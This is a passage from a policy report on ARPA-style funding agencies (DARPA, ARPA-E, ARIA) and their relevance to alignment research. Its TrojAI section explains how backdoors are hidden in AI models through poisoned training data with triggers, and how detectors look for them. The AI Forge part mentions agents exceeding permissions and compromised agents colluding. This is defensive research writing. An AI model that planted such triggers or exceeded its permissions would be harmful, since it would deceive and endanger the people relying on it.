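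Connected recipients received about 28% more money a year than others. They also filed about twice as many patents after the project began, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The gap in patents shrank but did not disappear when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only patents related to the project's industry. It also persisted when they adjusted for a recipient's earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding. These results suggest that the extra money was not just favoritism. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former employers that are not in any public record, and use that knowledge to choose well.

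Two other results support this reading. Some recipients became connected only partway through a project, when a former employee started managing another of their projects. They did no better than anyone else on the earlier project, which suggests that the advantage comes from the particular manager and not from the organization's general quality. The advantage was also largest among privately held companies, which outsiders know least about. By contrast, among the 20 biggest recipients, which took about half of DARPA's money, those with connections were no better at patenting than the average recipient.

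The evidence for private knowledge is still weaker than it looks. Connected recipients had more money to spend, and the main comparison adjusts for past funding but not for the size of the current award, so the extra money may explain the extra patents. Once a recipient had a connection, Ebrahimi and colleagues also counted it as connected on its later projects, so being classed as connected partly reflects continued DARPA funding. A manager from a leading robotics company will probably run a robotics programme, and a manager with no ties to that company might have chosen it too.

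The paper, a preliminary draft, makes pure cronyism a less likely explanation for DARPA's choices. It can't show that a manager chooses better than a panel would, because everyone in the data had already won DARPA funding. The question of cronyism matters more than usual for alignment because the field is small and almost any qualified manager would know many of the applicants.

### How ARPA-E managers choose projects

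The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which has funded energy technology within the US Department of Energy since 2009, allows a more direct comparison with peer review. Its program managers, called program directors, ask outside experts to score every full proposal but can disregard the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) used the agency's internal records to compare what the managers funded with what the reviewers would have funded.

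The study covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most with two to four reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. It ranked each programme's proposals by average score and set the cutoff at the number the manager had funded. In a programme on batteries for electric cars, for example, the manager funded nine of 74 proposals, so the cutoff fell after the nine with the highest averages. Among 165 finished projects across the agency, 55% had scored below the cutoff and would not have been funded under strict ranking.

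Managers still paid attention to the reviews. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if managers had simply followed the ranking. They were especially likely to fund a proposal that at least one reviewer loved. Once Goldstein and Kearney took the highest score into account, a low score from another reviewer made no detectable difference.

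This habit could help research between disciplines. A proposal to turn a theory of fair voting into a training method for AI might get a 5 from a social choice theorist and a 2 from a machine learning researcher who finds the engineering naive. Ranked by its average of 3.5, it would tie with a proposal that both reviewers thought was fairly good. A manager can instead ask why the theorist was so enthusiastic and whether a better engineer could fix the weaknesses.

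Proposals that reviewers called "creative" in their written comments were also more likely to get funding than others in the same programme with the same average score. But the word appeared in only about 2% of reviews, and Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so luck may explain part of the result.

The 165 finished projects had cost ARPA-E $393 million. By the end of 2015, 45% had led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. Projects from below the line did about as well as the rest, but the estimates are imprecise. The estimated rate of patent applications was 2.6 percentage points higher for projects from below the line, but the data are compatible with anything from about 20 points lower to 25 points higher. When Goldstein and Kearney redrew the line using each proposal's lowest score instead of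 its average, projects from below it were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

This does not mean the reviewers' scores were useless. Managers presumably funded a low-scoring proposal only when they saw merit that the reviewers had missed or undervalued, so the low scorers that got money were probably better than those that did not. The fairest test would compare them with the high-scoring proposals that managers turned down, but Goldstein and Kearney had no data on what became of those. They show that discretion gave ARPA-E a very different set of projects without obviously worse short-term results, but not whether that set was better.

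### Revising and ending projects

Managers at ARPA-E can also change a project once it is running. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found from the agency's records that managers did so often, mostly by changing the timeline. Poor performance prompted more changes than strong performance did. Azoulay and colleagues add that projects missing major milestones were far more likely to end early.

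ARPA-E teams were more likely to get extra time or money than to lose it, despite ARPA agencies' reputation for ruthlessly stopping weak projects. In the sample of 165 finished projects, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

ARPA-E projects that managers shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up at about the same size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that managers limit losses by moving money away from weak projects. That is plausible, but a cut can also damage a good project, for instance if the team loses its only engineer halfway through. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare the cut projects with similar struggling projects that managers left alone, and ARPA-E had no reason to create such a group.

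### What came of the money

ITIF's *Projects funded by ARPA-E are five times more likely…* (2018) reports a comparison by Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of ARPA-E with other Energy Department research programmes. ARPA-E's projects were five times as likely to lead to both a patent and a publication. The department's other offices would be expected to have few projects that produce both, because they mostly fund either basic science, which leads mainly to papers, or applied work, which leads mainly to patents. A more impressive result, which Azoulay and colleagues report from the same research, is that ARPA-E's awards led to patents more often than similar awards elsewhere in the department and to publications at least as often.

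*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with other clean-technology companies of similar age, 1,287 companies in all. The comparison companies included start-ups funded by another Energy Department office and applicants that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged. The rejected applicants are a particularly useful comparison because they had wanted the same money and come fairly close to getting it.

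In the four years after the award, the ARPA-E start-ups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 3.2 times. The comparison adjusts for each company's age, technology, earlier patents and venture capital. The rejected applicants patented no more than other clean-technology companies, so ARPA-E probably does not merely attract inventive applicants. Companies funded by the other office had no advantage either, so public money alone does not seem to explain the difference.

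Two main explanations remain. ARPA-E's money and advice may have helped the companies invent more, or its managers may have been good at spotting companies that would have invented more anyway. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate the two because ARPA-E did not award funding at random. Managers may also simply have pushed their companies to file patents, which the agency likes to publicize. A funder would be pleased with either main explanation, but only the first implies that the money caused the inventions.

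The start-ups had no clear business advantage. After the award, 52% of them raised venture capital, compared with 40% of other clean-technology companies, but the difference was within the margin of error once Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for the companies' histories. They estimated that the start-ups raised between 0.7 and 5.1 times as much as similar companies, a range that includes both a modest disadvantage and a large advantage. They also found no clear difference in how many companies survived, were acquired or went public.

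Rejected applicants did much worse than the winners and raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as other comparable companies. ARPA-E may attract companies with unusually risky plans, and its award may lift the winners to an average level. Alternatively, its managers may have correctly rejected companies that were going to struggle. The first explanation would fit a remark in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* that ARPA-E's failure rate should be higher than that of the department's applied programmes because its projects are riskier.

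The study's greatest weakness is its small sample of 25 companies, all from ARPA-E's first year, when the government was spending heavily on clean energy as part of the stimulus. The study also includes only start-ups that held awards themselves, so it misses companies that researchers later founded on the results of university projects. This gap makes the findings much less useful for alignment, where much of the work would start in universities.

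The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined ARPA-E as a whole in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), using case studies and other methods. Their committee singled out a director who empowers staff, managers with real authority over programmes and projects, and active management of those projects. It wrote only that these features had the potential to help ARPA-E achieve its mission. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the committee was less happy with ARPA-E's efforts to bring technology to market and thought the agency should rethink them.

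The assessment came when ARPA-E was about eight years old, too early to tell whether the agency had changed how the country produces or uses energy. Case studies can show how managers worked, but not what the same researchers would have done with ordinary grants. The assessment is also not independent of the other research. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee, Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to it, and Goldstein and Kearney's study of project selection began as work for it. Their access to internal records made the best studies possible, but it also means a small group produced much of the evidence.

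According to the E&E News article *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, a newer National Academies review found that ARPA-E has awarded more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 companies. Those companies have raised $15.2 billion from private investors, or about $3.60 for each dollar the agency awarded. The ratio doesn't measure the agency's effect, because some of the companies might have raised money without it. Of the 25 start-ups in the 2010 group, 56% had venture capital before their awards.

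The health agency ARPA-H is younger still. If its technologies take as long as DARPA's did, most of them will not reach users until well into the 2030s. Adam Russell, who had worked at ARPA agencies for 11 years before he helped set up ARPA-H, writes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he was surprised by how little anyone knew about what makes such an agency work. He notes that there are too few of them to provide a decent sample.

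### Where the model should work

Azoulay and colleagues rely partly on reasoning to decide which research suits the ARPA model, because there are so few agencies to compare. They think flexible hiring, manager-designed programmes, discretion over projects and active management support one another, but they present this as a proposal that needs testing. For example, a manager who can pick risky projects but cannot stop them may do worse than a cautious panel. If they are right, an imitator that copies only some of the practices may get little benefit from any of them.

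They think the model suits research only if the research serves a clear mission with goals that a manager can measure. They doubt that it would suit the American BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, because nobody can say what fraction of the brain is understood. Progress towards "making AI safe" can't be measured this way either, so an alignment programme would need a much narrower target.

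The technology should also be at an early stage but already exist in some form. Azoulay and colleagues describe progress as an S-shaped curve of a technology's performance against the effort put into it. The curve rises slowly while researchers work out the basics, then climbs steeply, and flattens as the technology matures. The ARPA model suits technologies near the start of the curve, which have improved little so far but could improve a lot. A manager has nothing to set targets for before the technology exists, and once it is nearly mature, companies can make the remaining improvements without a government agency taking risks for them.

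The last condition is an obstacle that stops good ideas from reaching users without help. In energy, a new company needs a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers from its first day. In medicine, start-ups can take a drug through early trials and then sell themselves to a large company, so an ARPA-style agency would have less to add. Such an obstacle gives an agency something useful to do, but it also makes it harder for the agency to get its own projects into use.

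Scholars disagree about whether an ARPA agency also needs a customer. Azoulay and colleagues report the economist David Mowery's view that having the military as a single customer was essential to DARPA's success. They themselves think the mission matters more, because the military now accounts for only a small share of demand for technologies such as computer chips. Richardson's results partly support both sides. About 60% of the 1990s products went directly to military buyers, but the 30% that went through companies had the greatest average impact.

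A programme can fail for lack of a buyer. A DARPA programme started in 1991 developed synthetic diamond for cooling electronics and cut the price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but Richardson's team still counted it as a failure. The armed services would have had to redesign most of their existing systems to use the diamond, and overheating was not a critical problem for them.

The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) has the ARPA name but has never had a reputation like DARPA's. The US government founded it in 2002 to find technology for bodies such as Customs and Border Protection, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. Its lack of autonomy may partly explain the difference in reputation. HSARPA's director reported to an under secretary who also oversaw other research. By contrast, the law that created ARPA-E gave it a separate budget and, as the National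 Academies point out, a director who reports straight to the secretary of energy.

HSARPA's managers also had no single customer. People who guard borders, protect presidents and rescue sailors need different equipment, so a programme useful to one group might be useless to the others. Both weaknesses fit what Azoulay and colleagues would predict. But HSARPA had to start work inside a department that the government was still assembling from 22 existing agencies, which would have hampered a research agency of any design.

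## DARPA and IARPA programmes on trustworthy AI

HACMS protected helicopters from hackers. Two other finished programmes dealt directly with AI systems, each on a problem close to alignment. DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme (XAI) tried to help people understand why a machine learning system behaves as it does. Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) looked for sabotage hidden inside AI models. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which applies the ARPA model to research for the US intelligence agencies. In 2026 DARPA opened two more programmes, CLARA and AI Forge. CLARA follows the usual pattern, while AI Forge gives a council many of the decisions a program manager would usually make.

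### Explainable AI

DARPA planned its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm et al., 2021). David Gunning, the program manager, started from six questions that a user might ask an AI system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error (Gunning, 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

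Machine learning researchers could not answer these questions alone. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the work also required good interfaces for presenting explanations and an understanding of the psychology of explanation. Each developer team had to work on both the models and the interfaces. For the psychology, the programme could draw on *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review that collected theories of explanation and ways to test explanations on people.

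*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists three technical strategies that DARPA proposed: deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. Roughly, deep explanation means training a neural network to use features that people recognize, the interpretable models strategy means choosing a more transparent kind of model from the start, and model induction means treating the system as a black box and fitting a simpler model to its behavior.

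The HACMS testers could see whether a helicopter left its permitted area. XAI's tests were harder to design because they had to measure what a person had understood. Gunning and Aha wanted users to trust a system "appropriately," which means trusting it less when it is likely to be wrong, so measuring trust alone is not enough. If a system is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time, and an explanation that only makes the user more confident does not raise that figure. An explanation helps only if it leads the user to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

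A team from the company Charles River Analytics and two universities found it difficult to explain AI agents in practice (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). They had to tailor explanations closely to each situation. Causal models allowed rich explanations, but the team could not always find a straightforward way to present them. People in the experiments formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the AI and often held on to them. Many agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle for the team to explain.

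Brittleness is a problem for every discipline in a mixed team. If an agent has learned tricks that fail when its surroundings change slightly, its actions may have no sensible reason for a designer to display or a psychologist to test. This is one team's experience, but funded teams have little reason to exaggerate how badly their work went.

Much of the research also addressed only part of what Gunning had asked. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), written while the programme was still running, describes XAI as largely focused on explaining specific decisions after a deep learning system had made them. Such explanations help a user understand why the system did something but are less useful for predicting when it will fail.

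XAI's clearest legacy is its name. The 2021 taxonomy traces the abbreviation to a 2004 paper and credits DARPA with popularizing it. For the influence of an article that DARPA staff published in 2019, the taxonomy cites a 2018 survey, so the survey must have covered an earlier DARPA document. Military use is harder to establish. The Pentagon's office for operational testing published a page on the project, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), but the page describes the project's aims and doesn't show that anyone used its tools.

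Later AI systems have made the problem harder. *AI Forge*, DARPA's 2026 list of research challenges for the programme of that name, concedes that interpretability methods do not currently scale. An agent's operator needs to know why the agent took a long sequence of actions, which an explanation of a single output won't reveal. DARPA also warns that automatically generated explanations can be fluent but false and lead users to trust a system too much. The stubborn misconceptions that Druce and colleagues encountered make this warning more worrying.

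### TrojAI

A trojan, or backdoor, is a harmful behavior that someone deliberately hides in an AI model. The model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, gives the example of an AI system that detects network intrusions. An attacker who tampers with the system's training data could teach it to ignore any traffic that contains the trigger. Organizations often get finished models from other companies or public collections and never see the training data, so TrojAI asked the research teams it funded to find trojans by inspecting the model itself.

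IARPA presented the idea to potential performers in February 2019, published its call in May and started the programme in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI, and it asked performers to remove trojans as well as find them.

The final report lists four performer teams, led by the chip designer ARM, the defense contractor Peraton and two research institutes, ICSI and SRI International. It also lists four test teams, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

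The testers built sets of models with and without trojans and kept some of them hidden. Performers submitted detection software, which the testers ran on the hidden models, and NIST published the results on a public leaderboard. The testers had planted the trojans themselves, so they knew the right answer for each model, whereas nobody in XAI could know the right answer about a user's understanding. The testers also studied whether detectors were overfitting, meaning that they learned quirks of the training examples that would not help on other models.

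Even a fair test can mislead a buyer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of models with trojans and flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models in the test have trojans, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 on the market has a trojan, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

The performers developed two main ways to find trojans. One was to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This was quick and worked best on small models when similar models were available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a trojan became too faint to detect. The other was to work backwards to find an input that would set off the trojan. This took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

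Other results were less encouraging. Reese and colleagues found that a detector for image models often failed on language models, and adapting it took a lot of work. Performers could weaken a trojan but could not be sure of removing it without damaging the model. They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may learn to associate the two, and an attacker could exploit the mistake. Natural trojans make it harder to tell sabotage from poor training, but they also mean that some of TrojAI's methods can find ordinary safety flaws.

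Large language models then changed the problem. When IARPA published its call, OpenAI's GPT-2 was three months old. TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first such models whose weights outside researchers could examine. The programme's existing methods worked poorly on these models. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers five tokens long. A clever search need not try them all, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording to find. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods "obsolete" for large language models.

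Language models had overtaken Elliott's work at DARPA, but they made TrojAI's problem harder and more important. The 2022 extension gave TrojAI time to respond, but not enough to solve the problem.

TrojAI produced data sets that researchers around the world have been able to use to develop new methods, although Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside involvement. They recommend combining several safeguards, such as checking where a model came from and monitoring it while it runs. The program manager, testers and performers wrote the final report together, and the increased investment in AI security it calls for would benefit their own field. But they are frank about what failed, and DARPA's new list of challenges still includes backdoors.

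TrojAI's success was much easier to measure than XAI's, but TrojAI drew on fewer disciplines. Most of its work fell within machine learning and computer security, whereas XAI needed psychologists and interface designers. Two programmes are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference fits Azoulay and colleagues' view that the ARPA model works best when a manager can measure progress.

### CLARA

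DARPA opened Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) to proposals in February 2026. The programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions by following logical rules. Machine learning handles a wide range of tasks but is hard to explain, while automated reasoning can prove its conclusions but struggles with large, messy problems. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that DARPA thinks companies usually just attach a reasoning tool to a language model and get only weak assurance. CLARA aims to integrate machine learning and automated reasoning much more closely.

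Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes two technical areas. Teams in the first develop methods that combine learning with reasoning. Teams in the second build a software library that lets these methods work together, with common data formats and tools for explaining the combined result. Possible uses include planning military actions, managing supply chains and treating patients with several illnesses.

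A CLARA project can receive up to $2 million for 15 months of work and an optional nine more. DARPA pays as teams reach milestones, which include demonstrations, reports and hackathons that test whether their software works together. It planned to make awards within 120 days of announcing the programme, a process that would normally take more than six months by Ranka's estimates.

### AI Forge and its changing list of challenges

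AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and NSF to fund university research on AI for national security. Its subject came from the White House. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office at NIST that tests advanced AI models. The plan also named the three fields that the programme should cover, which DARPA calls research thrusts:

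- AI interpretability, or making the behavior of AI systems understandable to people
- AI control, or making systems reliably carry out what people intend
- adversarial robustness, or keeping systems working while someone attacks them

In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on specific challenges. DARPA published the resulting list in June, with five challenges in each thrust, and promised to revise it every six months.

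DARPA argues that companies neglect these challenges because solving them brings no immediate profit. This argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few customers need a system that keeps learning from new data while an enemy tries to corrupt it. But a company that sells AI agents already has good reason to work on another of the challenges, stopping agents from exceeding their permissions.

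Descriptions of AI Forge differ because its list of thrusts and challenges has already changed. DARPA's and NSF's programme pages name three thrusts, as the June list did. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists four thrusts but only nine challenges for the second round of funding. The additional thrust, AI assurance, overlaps with the June list. One of its two challenges is to verify scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts, a subject that the June list put under interpretability. The other, on justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change, resembles a June challenge on control.

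DARPA revises the list often, which keeps it current but makes preparing an ambitious proposal risky. One June challenge was how groups of AI agents could keep cooperating after an attacker had taken over some of them. DARPA wanted secure protocols and incentives that resist manipulation, which would have suited a team of security engineers and game theorists. No challenge title on the newer list mentions groups of agents, although one of the broader challenges may cover them. A team that missed the first round might have to rewrite its proposal to fit.

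Neither list includes the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow. In a military programme the chain of command largely determines this, so AI Forge is unlikely to fund philosophers or social choice theorists who work on that question.

### A council in place of a manager

AI Forge has a program manager, Matthew Marge, but several bodies share many of the decisions that one person would normally make. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) describes the arrangement. A Governing Council, with DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead, provides the basic funding and approves projects. AI companies form a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and credits for using their models. A second advisory board contributes national security problems and possible uses. All of them meet with universities in the AI Forge forum, which the nonprofit Riverside Research administers.

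Jackel and Elliott chose their own problems, but AI Forge started with a field chosen by the White House and a list of problems that companies and agencies had agreed on. A consensus list involves likely users early, but it may leave out a problem that only one person has noticed. The companies are also helping to set the agenda for research on controlling their own products. They know where the problems are but may prefer research that does not embarrass them.

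DARPA began looking for teams on June 1, 2026, with a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, and DARPA received nearly 130 in about three weeks. The number of responses shows wide interest, and DARPA takes it as proof of urgent nationwide demand. It is weak evidence of how many good projects are waiting for money, because a university can describe its strengths in eight pages with little effort.

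GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes a competition for the awards. Riverside Research sends the call to universities and passes their abstracts (short proposals) to the Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Involving two agencies may make favoritism harder than leaving the choice to one manager, but it could also make it harder to fund an idea that only one person believes in.

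A university may submit only one abstract per round, on a single challenge, so the toughest competition may be among groups at the same university. DARPA also expects to make only "several" awards a year. If 65 universities applied and six won, about 9% would succeed, slightly below the 10–20% that Jackel could fund.

The rule is awkward for work between disciplines. A team can include researchers from other universities, but a project that needs both interpretability and control must enter under one of them. DARPA describes the thrusts as parts of an interconnected strategy, but none of the steps GovSignals lists assigns a team to combine the results. CLARA's second technical area is meant to do this.

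Many alignment researchers cannot lead a project because only US universities and military academies may apply, and lead investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. A university can bring in an outside partner with approval, but an independent alignment nonprofit can't apply on its own.

DARPA originally expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. In the first round, the limit was $1.5 million for 12 months, with computing paid for separately. CLARA offers up to $2 million over two years. The Defense Department also funds longer-term university work on a problem similar to CLARA's. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million grant to researchers at five universities to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning.

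A year is short for a mixed team that still has to learn to work together, and a university may need months to hire a researcher. One-year awards favor groups that already know each other and have most of the staff they need.

The published steps for AI Forge include only a final demonstration before the Governing Council, rather than a manager's regular calls and visits. The council may well check on projects in between, but its main way to change direction seems to be the next round of funding. Marge advertises six-month cycles, but each project lasts a year, so the council will choose the next group before the current projects have final results.

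The companies' contribution could be worth more to researchers than the money. TrojAI could not study the internals of a large language model until LLaMA became available, and few universities can afford to run the biggest models themselves. But credits for using a company's model don't necessarily let researchers examine its weights. Without that access, a team can still study how the model behaves, but it may have to use openly available models to study internal mechanisms. It would then still need to persuade a company to try its method on a private model, as Boeing tried HACMS methods on its own aircraft.

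AI Forge is better placed than TrojAI was to get its results used, because the companies that could adopt them helped choose the problems. Universities are also expected to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so researchers outside the forum can use it. CAISI could use new methods in its own tests, but it has little power to make companies act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to follow CAISI's advice. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October 2026 that three of its senior officials will move to the White House.

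DARPA has used a pitch day to spend money quickly before. At an event on AI and biology in December 2024, DARPA (2024) chose 42 projects from 77 presentations and signed agreements the same day. Twenty-nine of the winners had never worked with the agency. AI Forge has moved more slowly. Its first call has closed, but GovSignals' page lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results, though it may not yet include all the contracts. GovSignals promised a schedule for the next round on October 23, 2026.

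## How ARIA works and how it is held to account

Britain's ARIA has kept the single program manager, whom it calls a Programme Director, rather than dividing the role's decisions among several bodies as AI Forge does. However, it has no military customer, and it funds research in fields from plant biology to AI. The fullest public account of how it works is the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of a hearing with ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur, and its chair, Matt Clifford. Both had reason to present the agency well, but the MPs pressed them hard on money and control.

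### Independence by law

Dominic Cummings, an adviser to then prime minister Boris Johnson, came up with the idea for ARIA. When MPs examined the bill to create it in April 2021, people with experience of DARPA gave evidence, but Cummings apparently refused. Chi Onwurah, then an opposition spokeswoman, complained in Hansard (2021) that the MPs could rely only on what he had already said. She now chairs the Commons committee that questions ARIA.

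The ARIA Act gives the agency a broad mission and, unusually, refers to its appetite for risk. Clifford told the committee that this helps in dealings with the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, because Parliament has already accepted that ARIA will fund research that is unlikely to succeed. ARIA can tolerate research that fails completely, but Clifford said it has no appetite for risk in its own finances.

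Britain had tried something similar before. Emily Darlington, an MP who had helped set up the Technology Strategy Board, said its founders had also studied DARPA and tried to build in risk, but that this willingness to take risks faded as the organisation became Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Clifford, a former member of Innovate UK's board, replied that Innovate UK has no separate mandate to take risks. ARIA opened only in January 2023, so it is too early to know whether a law can keep an agency taking risks for longer.

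ARIA's budget is about £1 billion over five years, while DARPA's is $4 billion a year. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency. When ARIA needs cash, its finance staff ask their counterparts in the sponsoring government department, who do not review individual programmes. Kit Malthouse, a former minister, found this hard to believe and kept asking about it. He also asked whether the government had demanded savings from ARIA the year before, when it was looking for them everywhere else. Clifford said no, and Gur knew of no such request.

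Despite this freedom, ARIA did not spend quickly. Onwurah cited a press report that it had spent only £16.5 million on research in two years. Gur answered that the first Programme Directors had arrived in August 2023 and that ARIA had since committed roughly £400 million, which it would pay out over three to five years. His answer is reasonable, because an agency that relies on individual judgment has to find the individuals first, then give them time to look for a problem.

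### Who takes over the results

ARIA has plenty of autonomy but no customer, whereas HSARPA, the American homeland security agency, had several customers and little autonomy. Clifford wants other funders and investors to take over the work, and he would count a programme as a failure if it still depended on ARIA after three to five years. Allison Gardner, another MP on the committee, objected that a difficult experiment may only just have started working by then. She said ARIA did not sound much different from the short-term funding researchers already suffer from.

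Clifford took his rule from venture capital, where it makes sense because a good company should attract new investors. It would work less well for alignment, because a free tool that shows when AI agents are colluding might be valuable to the public but unprofitable for any company. The lack of a second funder would then be weak evidence against the tool. Regulators might want it, but Gur admitted that ARIA had at first kept too much distance from them. ARIA's programme on brain technology changed his mind, because the researchers knew things about the newest devices that regulators needed to know.

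### From a broad field to a funded team

ARIA works in what it calls opportunity spaces, broad fields it considers important and neglected. A Programme Director designs a programme within one of them. ARIA hires directors in batches for terms of three to five years. Three-quarters of the first eight had mainly academic backgrounds, so ARIA looked for people from industry and start-ups for the second batch. By September 2025 it had 16 directors.

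Directors in the second batch had to find at least one other idea before they could work on the one they had arrived with. ARIA also encourages directors to look outside their own field. Jenny Read, a vision scientist, expected to apply vision science to robots but concluded that the robots' hardware was what needed work.

ARIA publishes each director's programme thesis and invites comments from anyone. The director then asks the chief executive for a budget and has to address the social and ethical questions the programme raises. After the call for proposals, outside experts review the applications, but the director can disregard their advice. Gur described reviewers who could not understand how ARIA could pass over the best-known person in a field, whereas the director preferred a junior researcher whose idea fitted the thesis better. He did not say how any of the junior researchers' projects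 turned out. ARPA-E's managers use their discretion in much the same way.

Directors review every project each quarter and mark it red, amber or green. The first director to launch a programme decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and moved to close them. ARPA-E's teams, by contrast, were more likely to gain time or money than to lose either. Two projects are too few to show that ARIA is stricter, and Clifford said that most of the hard decisions about what to stop were still to come.

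ARIA also awards small grants, called opportunity seeds, for single ideas within an opportunity space. It pays activation partners, many of them investors, to help scientists turn research into companies, and these partners are its nearest substitute for a customer.

In August 2026 ARIA merged 14 opportunity spaces into seven. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA and became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, said the agency had noticed patterns across the old ones. According to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026), Mathematics for Safe AI joined Collective Flourishing in an enlarged Trust Everything, Everywhere. Work on computers that imitate living systems went into a separate space, Nature-Inspired Computation.

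ARIA's two most relevant programmes are both in the merged space, according to its *Funded projects*. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme on mathematical proof, and Scaling Trust deals with interacting agents. Fisher said she would choose this space if she were a new director, because trust is her own field. But AI safety no longer has its own space, and ideas in the merged one include secure communication between brains and ways to authenticate biological samples. The space's description also mentions tools that let "a plurality of minds coexist and thrive." That could cover the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow, but neither programme addresses that question directly.

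### Scaling Trust

Suppose a shopper's AI agent hires a delivery robot through another company's agent. The two agents have to agree on a price, prove that they are allowed to make the deal and check that the parcel arrived. Encryption can protect their messages but can't show that the robot left the parcel on the right doorstep. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* makes the general point that the tools that let strangers do business online do not extend into the physical world.

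Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million, is meant to fill the gap. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes its goal as AI agents that can coordinate securely on people's behalf, both online and in the physical world. The work needs cryptographers, security engineers, machine learning researchers and hardware builders, and economists can study how the agents bargain. ARIA began with short discovery projects, much like DARPA's seedlings, between December 2025 and February 2026. In one, a Cambridge computer scientist examined supply-chain data that others can verify cryptographically, and another was about "trusted molecular memory." ARIA (2026) issued its first call for proposals on February 10, so the discovery projects probably had more influence on later decisions than on that call.

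The programme has three tracks: a test arena, tools and fundamental research. The tools are open-source agents and components that work out what a user wants, negotiate, write the rules for an exchange and check the result. In the first call, *ARIA Scaling Trust* listed awards for tools of £200,000 to £2 million for three to 12 months. Researchers on the fundamental research track look for theory that could replace trial and error with guarantees. The tools and research tracks now accept applications at any time. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to 18 months, with a chance of renewal, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter.

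The arena will be a physical place in Britain where AI agents run small organizations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Teams will compete for a prize pool of several million pounds. The contract to build and run the arena is worth up to £10 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, or about a fifth of the programme's budget. Elliott's DARPA programme also funded a separate group to build a shared test world. ARIA had planned to open the arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. It is building the arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design.

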